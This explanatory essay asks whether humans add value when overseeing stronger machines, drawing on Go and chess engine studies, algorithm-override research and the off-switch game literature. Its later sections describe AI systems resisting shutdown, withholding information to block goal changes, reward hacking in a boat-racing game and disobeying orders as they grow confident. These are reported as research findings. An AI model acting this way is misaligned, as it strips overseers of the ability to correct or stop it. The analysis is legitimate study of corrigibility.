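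Go, a board game in which players surround territory, is a more dramatic case. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. As Shoresh and Loewenstein point out, people could easily beat the attacking program, so it hadn't won by being better at Go in general.

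People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. But a computer had found the weakness first, after playing huge numbers of games against KataGo. Strong players had used such programs for years without finding a reliable way to beat them, which suggests that people who watch a machine closely may still need another machine to show them where it fails.

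KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this type. Later researchers tested that defence and others, including a different kind of network and repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat every version tested. A program can therefore have weaknesses that remain after determined efforts to remove them, which somewhat supports keeping people involved. It's less clear that people, rather than machines, will find those weaknesses. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention earlier work that improved a program's results on chess puzzles of this sort by combining several different versions of it, so machines can also supply the different point of view.

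### An extra queen

A person can also beat a much stronger engine by starting with more pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. The blogger was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3550, a gap that would give a person roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Result for titotal |
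|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in the first 4 games |
| Rook | 1 win after about 50 games |
| Knight | lost every game |

The strategy was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, so titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 per cent. After both sides exchanged all their bishops and knights, the lead would be 27 to 18, or 50 per cent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped less because rooks start in the corner and usually come into play late, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the advantage.

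titotal won these games without finding better moves than Stockfish would have found in the same positions, and an engine with the extra queen would have won more reliably. The experiment is evidence that extra resources can overcome a gap in skill, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can control a more capable system if they have enough power over its environment. How much the extra resources help still depends on the players' skill. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, about 600 at a strong club level, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces by accident.

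One objection is that Stockfish was trained to play well from ordinary positions, not from a queen down. It evaluates each move against the best reply even when it is a queen down, so it doesn't favor moves that an amateur would probably answer badly. titotal similarly suggests that a grandmaster playing without a rook might do better than Stockfish would, by choosing traps that suit a weak opponent. Leela's developers have since trained networks specifically for games with a missing piece, and people find these much harder to beat. So the experiment overstates how much an extra queen would help an amateur against an engine built for such games, though some handicap would still be large enough for the amateur to win.

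### What the person contributes at the board

Of the four contributions a person might make, catching errors has the best support from chess. In Edwards's win over Lobanov, his drawn endgame and the KataGo games, people recognised a mistake by a program much stronger than they were, and each time they knew what kind of mistake to look for. The simulated teams suggest that such mistakes still occur when the gap in strength is large, but are very difficult to find in time.

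Private information mattered less. Edwards chose his opening against Osipov because Osipov had handled it inaccurately before. But he learned this from old games, which developers could also give to an engine.

The objective matters even in a game where everybody wants to win. An engine may score several openings at 0.00, meaning that each should lead to a draw with best play. A player who needs a win should prefer the one that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong, and Edwards recommends choosing openings this way. The engine's score measures something slightly different from the player's goal, which is to beat a particular opponent. This gap is easier to close than the one between winning and a child's interest in chess, since a developer can program an engine to avoid draws.

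The extra queen doesn't directly support any of the four. It shows how a person with little skill could enforce a decision, but that matters to authority only if the person also has a right to decide. Freestyle and correspondence chess don't test that right, because their rules give the human player the final choice of move. A finalist who approved the engine's first choice on every turn would still have full authority and might share the world title.

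## What people add to stronger predictors outside chess

In chess, a human partner has little private information, because almost everything that decides a game is on the board. A manager who interviews a job applicant, or a judge who sees a defendant in court, may learn things that a prediction program never receives. If private information is as useful as the "bigger game" argument implies, these people should do better than the program when they override it. Researchers have compared people with statistical predictions since before the 1950s, and more recent studies have measured the overrides themselves.

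### The broken leg

The standard example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

Meehl spent much of his career defending formulas, but he accepted exceptions like this one. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the data used to build it may not include a single case. The observer doesn't need such data, because everybody knows that a serious injury keeps people at home.

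The example works because the extra fact is nearly decisive. Suppose the formula gives the man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema, or odds of nine to one. A new fact makes him more likely to stay at home than to go only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. A broken leg easily passes that test. A headache might be twice as common among people who stay in, which lowers his chance of going from 90 per cent to 82, so the observer should still expect him to go. If the formula had given him only a 60 per cent chance, the same headache would have reversed the prediction. The closer a reliable formula's prediction is to certainty, the stronger a person's reason for overriding it has to be.

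Some of Meehl's opponents had a broader objection. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Allport is right if somebody knows more about the delinquent. But being unique doesn't make his chance more likely to be above 80 per cent than below it. Anyone using a different figure still needs a particular fact about him, like the broken leg.

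Clinicians rarely predict more accurately than formulas. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl cited a review of 136 studies, no more than 5 per cent of which found clinicians' informal predictions more accurate than statistical ones. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate in the most stringent sample. Most of this research compares a person with a formula, so it doesn't directly test a person who starts from the formula's answer and occasionally changes it.

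In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust still accepted that a clinician could beat a formula by spotting a rare fact. But they wrote that "when operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on cognitive science papers). They thought clinicians might do better if they overrode formulas less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

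### Managers and judges who overruled an algorithm

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire anyone they liked. Turnover in these jobs was high, so the researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15 per cent longer.

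The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was available. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something useful in the interview, these workers should have stayed at least as long as those hired by managers who made fewer.

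Managers at unpopular workplaces might make more exceptions and lose more workers, so the researchers also looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired later. These workers stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Where the researchers could measure productivity, they found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for better work.

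These results concern averages, so some of the exceptions may have been good ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) looked for differences between individual American bail judges. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, after seeing an algorithm's recommendation based on the predicted risk of misconduct.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so it is hard to tell whether the judge was right to detain them. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges saw similar defendants on average. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

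The researchers found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on what set these judges apart is only suggestive. The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and the unsuccessful ones seemed to overreact to striking events.

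The successful judges show that people can add value to a machine's predictions in a high-stakes job. But all the judges could observe the defendant in person, and most still did harm when they overrode the recommendation, so access to private information was not enough. To keep only the good overrides, a court would have to know which judges make them, and a judge's confidence is unlikely to be a good guide.

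### Radiologists and the patient's history

Field studies like these can't easily show whether a person lacked useful information or had it and used it badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these cases. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI used only the X-ray, so the history gave the radiologists information it lacked.

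The history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's predictions were accurate enough to do the same, but on average they didn't. They helped when the AI was confident and made the assessments worse when it was uncertain. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) explain in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own. Amin and colleagues' model of a person who double-counts shared evidence describes the second mistake.

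Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. This would be an odd result for the "bigger game" argument, because the radiologists had private information that mattered and the best arrangement would often ignore it. The hospital could avoid this by including the history in the AI's input, but then the radiologists would no longer have information that the AI lacked.

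Radiologists can also trust an AI too much. Margondai and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which researchers presented deliberately wrong suggestions as coming from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, and experience protected them only partly. Telling radiologists to trust AI more, or less, would fix one problem and make the other worse, so they need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong.

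### How common complementarity is

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* to find out how often people and AI do better together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the results as 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

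People working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). When the person was the stronger partner, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In the experiments where the AI was stronger, the pair still did better than the person alone (g = 0.74). Together with the −0.54, this puts the average pair a little over halfway between the person's performance and the AI's. People moved towards the better answers but didn't adopt enough of them, or dropped their own answers when they should have kept them.

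Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows the same pattern with one interface and one pool of participants. The AI was equally accurate at both of these tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When participants departed from the AI's answers, they introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they introduced per 100 bird images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust themselves. If so, people become worse at supervising a machine as it overtakes them, even if they still have some information that it lacks.

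The review covers a narrow range of work. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from tasks in which participants chose among fixed options, such as classifying an image, and people made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems. About 10 per cent came from open-ended creative tasks, such as producing a text or picture. Pairs did somewhat better than the stronger partner alone on the creative tasks (g = 0.19), but this estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and the gain could be due to chance. The difference in results between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

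In creative work, the person sets more of the objective and may have to decide what a picture should show before an AI can fill in the details. This fits the "bigger game" argument, although the experiments didn't measure whether people's choice of subject produced the gain.

The 2024 review mostly covers older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and extract data.

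| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pair compared with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The general pattern held even though nearly all the studies were different. The automated method could have introduced errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. The newer review also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. It can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

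Most of the experiments in the newer review couldn't test complementarity. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help AI. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that when the AI is more accurate, people could improve their results by always following it. They ask why, apart from ethical and legal considerations, a person should then be involved.

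### Trials in medicine and forecasting

Doctors are a good test because they have more expertise than most participants in laboratory experiments. Margondai and colleagues report a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

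Goh and colleagues then tested decisions about treatment and care, which require more than naming the disease. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), they gave 92 doctors a set of cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but there was no clear difference between their scores and those of GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 therefore helped the doctors, but there was still no sign that they improved on it. Both trials used written cases, so the doctors had little of the private information they might get from examining a patient.

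A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening divided the work differently. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that, among about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. This is strong evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together. But no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so we can't tell from the trial how much the radiologists improved on the AI.

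Doctors who use AI could also lose the skill they need to contribute. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists. Before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, so the drop may not reflect a loss of skill. If it does, an AI that improves doctors' work today could leave them less able to notice its mistakes later.

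In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 991 people to forecast future events. People with a GPT-4 assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than a group with a weaker assistant that made no forecasts. The GPT-4 assistant helped both when it followed advice on good forecasting and when it was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. The main comparison was between groups of people, so it shows that AI helps forecasters but not whether they add anything to it.

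### Asking people only when the machine is unsure

A person who is less accurate than the machine overall could still help if asked only about its likely mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with 1,886 questions on general and specialist knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people answered them without help, and so did GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025.

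The researchers set aside 300 of the questions because the AI got nearly all of them right. They kept part of the remainder for testing, and on those questions the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and a majority vote of the people 49.9 per cent. They then used each side's confidence to choose between the two answers. The best version of this method was right 69.3 per cent of the time, a gain of about four questions in 952 over the AI alone. The study was much too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

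The people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have answered about 78 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers' rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible improvement, because the AI's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors.

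Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions of this type, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent to 38.3 per cent. The AI alone scored 37.7 per cent, which put people ahead by less than one question.

The improvement came mainly from copying the AI. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the AI had answered correctly. It rose by 5.3 points on those the AI had answered wrongly, which could be due to chance. The AI answered only 38 per cent of the questions correctly, but those questions account for about two thirds of the overall improvement (0.377 × 17.4 = 6.6 of the 9.9 points). People often settled on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

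Another method had the AI divide each question into smaller ones and ask people only about those it was unsure of. This helped with some questions about long documents and online searches, but not with detecting deception, where people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. When the conversation was about gardening, for instance, the AI wrote smaller questions about the gardening advice but none about whether anything suspicious was going on.

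This is a small but clear example of a machine missing the wider context. It also shows how a person can keep a formal role in a decision without getting to use what they know. Nobody asked the people the relevant question, although without help they had done slightly better than the AI at one of the deception tasks. In that task, they tended to notice manipulation, while the AI picked up technical threats.

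The results may not apply to experts, since the participants were members of the public recruited online. A specialist would probably catch more of the AI's mistakes on the harder science questions. Developers have also since released much stronger models, which make fewer mistakes.

### Having information and using it

A person may fail to improve on a machine because they have no useful knowledge beyond what the machine uses, or because they use their knowledge badly. On 8.9 per cent of the questions in Xu and colleagues' study, only the people were right, but the researchers managed to turn this into a gain of only 0.4 percentage points. The radiologists also had valuable information in the patient's history, and the successful bail judges show that some overrides can be informed. It isn't clear how many managers in the hiring study learned anything useful from their interviews.

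Training people to combine evidence won't help much unless they already have useful information and are using it badly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the 2024 review underestimates people because most of its experiments gave them little chance to learn. They found that only 10 of its 74 papers reported conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases and no practice, so participants had to decide when to trust an AI while having hardly any way to find out when it was wrong.

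The average g relative to the better partner was 0.12 in experiments with feedback and −0.17 in those without it, although the difference could be due to chance. When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may make an AI's answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

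The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so the ones that provided it may also have had easier tasks. In three experiments with more detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had some indication of how good it was. That would improve their results toward the AI's level, but not necessarily beyond it.

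Feedback is also hard to get in some of the jobs where people most want to keep control. A radiologist may learn within weeks whether a patient had cancer, but a manager never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done, or a judge what a detained defendant would have done if released. Without an analysis like the one economists did of the bail judges, people in these jobs could repeat the same bad override for years.

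People can also give the machine their private information, as the parent could, though each fact they share leaves them one less reason to override it. Rare facts are harder to share, as Meehl's example suggests, because nobody thinks to include a question about them. A formula that accepts only fixed inputs can't account for a broken leg, but a language model can if someone mentions it, without being told that broken legs keep people at home. The remaining human advantage would then be knowing about the leg and recognizing that it is worth mentioning.

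### Complementarity as evidence

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) defend a more limited role for complementarity, which these results could make look like the wrong goal. They accept several criticisms of it as a test. It can be applied only after someone knows the right answers, so it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust an AI about the next patient. It treats a tiny improvement like a large one and ignores the time and effort the improvement took. It can also hide harm to a minority of patients if the average improves.

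They defend past complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable. They adopt the view that someone may reasonably accept a result if the process behind it usually gives good results. A patient can't check a diagnosis, but may have good reason to accept one from a doctor and an AI that have repeatedly done better together than either alone. The patient would also want other evidence, such as tests at other hospitals and a system for monitoring errors.

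Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability. Nobody can improve on an AI that makes no mistakes, but a doctor who always deferred to it would still be part of a reliable process. Complementarity also isn't sufficient, because a person who is right 30 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 35 per cent of the time would achieve it by being right 40 per cent of the time together, and they would still usually be wrong.

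This explains why complementarity is worth measuring, but it doesn't make complementarity more common. By the same reasoning, if doctors working with an AI have repeatedly done worse than the AI alone, patients have evidence that they would be better off with the AI alone. Such evidence also goes out of date quickly, and a hospital that updates its AI every few months may never have a long record of how doctors perform with the current version.

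### The objective was already settled

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the measure of success in advance. The hiring study looked mainly at how long workers stayed, the bail study at misconduct before trial, and the radiology experiment at diagnostic accuracy. The studies are good tests of whether people can help by using private information or catching errors, but they mostly don't test whether people can help by deciding what result to aim for, which was the parent's main contribution in the game against the child.

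Some apparent mistakes could therefore be disagreements about the objective. A judge may release a single parent who is slightly more likely to miss a court date, because detention would put the children into care. Researchers who count only misconduct would see this as a bad prediction. But different objectives don't explain every bad override. Few judges would say that overreacting to a striking event serves their objective, and few managers want workers who leave sooner and do no better work while they stay.

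The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Of these, 48 do 1 unit of harm each and two are disasters that do 100 units each, for a total of 248. A reviewer prevents one of the disasters but adds 20 mistakes that do 1 unit of harm each. The number of mistakes rises to 69, so accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 93.1, but total harm falls to 168. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the reviewer made the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail, where it may be worth involving people if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

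A developer who knew these costs could train the AI to avoid disasters, and it might then do so better than the reviewer. The person would contribute by setting the cost at 100. To measure the value of this, an experiment would have to let some participants change the machine's objective, then ask them whether they were happier with the results. The hiring, bail and radiology studies did nothing like this.

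These studies also don't address a person's authority to decide. In bail cases, the law gives that authority to the judge, however accurate the algorithm is. But the findings do affect how a judge should use it, because a judge whose overrides are usually wrong has good reason to follow the recommendation more often.

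## Whether a goal can be handed over, and when a machine accepts correction

In the studies of doctors, judges and managers, researchers fixed the objective before anybody made a decision. People who want to keep the goal and delegate everything else must be able to do the same. They can in chess because the rules define winning completely, so a player who asks an engine to win won't discover midway through the game that checkmate was the wrong goal. But a family that asks an AI agent for the cheapest possible holiday may realize, on seeing a plan with two night buses and a shared bathroom, that it cared about several things it hadn't mentioned.

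### Goals that change when the plan arrives

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people usually work out what they want in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only way across she can find is a log that is narrow at one end. She has poor balance and could be badly hurt if she fell, so she decides the lake is no longer worth the trouble. Dewey concluded that it is irrational to treat a goal as fixed before finding out what it takes to reach it and what would follow.

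A defender of delegation could reply that the woman's values never changed. She always wanted to avoid injury, and only learned a fact about a log that a machine could have told her. Dewey partly agreed. He thought deliberation has to stop at things a person simply holds dear, but he denied that people already know how much weight to give each of them. A man who normally buys cheap, durable suits may need one for interviews that could lead to a much better-paid job. His past purchases don't settle how much style should count this time, and he has to decide that while comparing the suits.

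If Dewey is right, the parent choosing between two chess moves may not have had a ten-to-one weighting until the choice came up. Move B is still better for any weight above 0.975, but a record of earlier games is weaker evidence of the current weight.

Dewey's argument shows more convincingly that people can't state their goals in advance than that nobody could predict them. A machine with detailed information about the man might predict that he would choose the stylish suit, even if he formed that preference only in the shop. So the argument counts against relying only on a goal written down at the start, but it doesn't establish that a machine would always have to ask again.

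### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that a designer gives an AI with the terms an employer gives a worker. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify everything that matters. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

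Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider errors in AI objectives "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one case, OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The program learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

Specifying more of the goal doesn't always help. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. In such cases an employer can do better by weakening the reward for whatever is easy to measure. The same could apply to a self-driving car, since a designer can easily reward it for arriving quickly but not for helping other drivers merge.

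People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. If both sides expect to learn something important later, they may sign a simple contract now and plan to renegotiate. Someone who sets a machine's goal once and then defers to the machine gives up the chance to revise that goal. The loss is probably greater with a more capable machine, because it will consider more plans that the person never thought to rule out. To keep control of the goal, the person therefore has to review plans before the machine carries them out and change the instructions when a plan reveals something they left out.

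Human workers fill many gaps in their instructions without asking, so this may not guarantee people a continuing role. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes across a room. The worker walks around a vase that appears in the way, because law and custom add an implied term against breaking things and the worker expects to be penalized for ignoring it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

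A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients. The robot would need to work out which norms apply, as the worker does. Language models can now do a fair amount of this, since they learn from text in which people constantly explain what is and isn't acceptable. That makes delegation safer, but the machine also needs to consult its owner less. The owner is still needed for terms that nobody else could guess, such as protecting a cheap vase because it was her mother's last present.

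Renegotiation also requires both parties to agree. An employee may demand payment before accepting new terms, and the old contract determines how strong their position is. A machine could have a similar reason to resist a new goal, because a plan that serves the new goal will usually score worse on the old one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a sufficiently capable machine might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its goal.

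### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes to remove this reason for resistance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. He traces this approach to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. Dewey also blamed Aristotle for the belief in fixed ends, and argued in *Human Nature and Conduct* that it should have disappeared from ethics when science abandoned it in the seventeenth century.

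Russell accepts that the standard model works in chess. In other settings, he thinks people will almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will have a reason to prevent interference. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

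He suggests three principles instead. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

The uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn more. If it can't, it may as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as though it were certain. But when someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence about what they want, which a machine with Russell's objective can use.

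### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a formal model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
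- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

The person knows U, the action's value to them, and the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. If the person never makes a mistake, they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting for the person's decision is then never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot's estimate allows for U being either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot estimates a 99 per cent chance that the action is good. If the person stops the action, it would have left them worse off, so the correction serves the robot's goal.

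People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. The robot expects

20p − 10 from acting, and 10(p − e) from deferring.

At p = 0.6, acting yields 2 and deferring yields 6 − 10e, so deferring is better if e is below 0.4. At p = 0.95, it is better only if e is below 0.05. In general, for p above one half, the robot should defer only if

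e < 1 − p.

For a person who errs 5 per cent of the time, the results are:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |

The person is equally reliable in every row, so the robot's reason to defer shrinks and finally reverses only because the robot has learned more about what the person wants. This is a serious problem for the "bigger game" argument, because a machine that understood the wider context would be close to the bottom row.

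Deferring gains 10 whenever the person stops a bad action and loses 10 whenever they stop a good one, so deferring is worthwhile only if more than half of their interventions are right. Campagner and colleagues found the same condition for a doctor who overrides an AI. At p = 0.99, with the person erring 5 per cent of the time, only about 16 per cent of interventions would be right. Russell's robot therefore defers to people because they improve its decisions, not because they have a right to decide.

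Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They assume a more realistic person, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. (Someone who errs 5 per cent of the time when the action is worth 10 would err about 43 per cent of the time when it is worth 1.) The gain from deferring is

σ² × (the person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance of a correction),

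where responsiveness is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, with each extra unit of value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as though lightning had struck it. As σ approaches zero, the first term disappears, so a robot that is certain what an action is worth will defer only to a person who never errs. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

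High stakes can give a machine reason to defer for longer. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good should defer to anyone who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time, rather than 1 per cent. So even a well-informed machine could have good reason to ask before acting, provided it recognises that the action could be disastrous.

A person's private information can also give a robot a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot might have an exact model of a person's preferences and still lack a crucial fact that the person has. But when the robot has information that the person lacks, it will predict more mistakes from them. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when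 its goals match the person's.

A designer might try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also warn that their model covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

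### Obedience and missing features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from the many orders it receives. The robot then does whatever those preferences favour, even if the person ordered something else. The paper compares it with a robot that always obeys.

If its model of the person is correct, the best possible inferring robot does at least as well as the obedient one in every round. The two behave identically only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, the inferring robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway. Orders then make no difference, but the person gets more of what they want than an obedient robot could provide.

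These results depend on the robot's model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which each action had ten features that might matter to the person. When the robot's model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it should have been but still outperformed a robot that always followed orders. The robot disobeyed too often when its model left features out, and it could then do worse than the robot that always followed orders.

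A family that objects to night buses in the holiday plan, for example, is reacting to a feature it hadn't thought of, and a machine whose model omits comfort will interpret the objection as a mistake about price. The simulations also assume that the person's preferences stay the same. If people revise their goals on seeing a plan, as Dewey thought, then a long record of past orders could make a machine confident about preferences that the person no longer has. Russell lists changing preferences among the unsolved problems of his approach, along with the risk that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

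As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey every order for an initial period and check whether its model would have led it to follow a typical first order. If the robot would often have disobeyed under that model, the model probably lacks something important, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the performance of robots whose models were missing features, without worsening that of robots with complete models. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

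### When the machine's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such a machine accepts correction only if its designers have already got the important things right. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for Russell's approach.)

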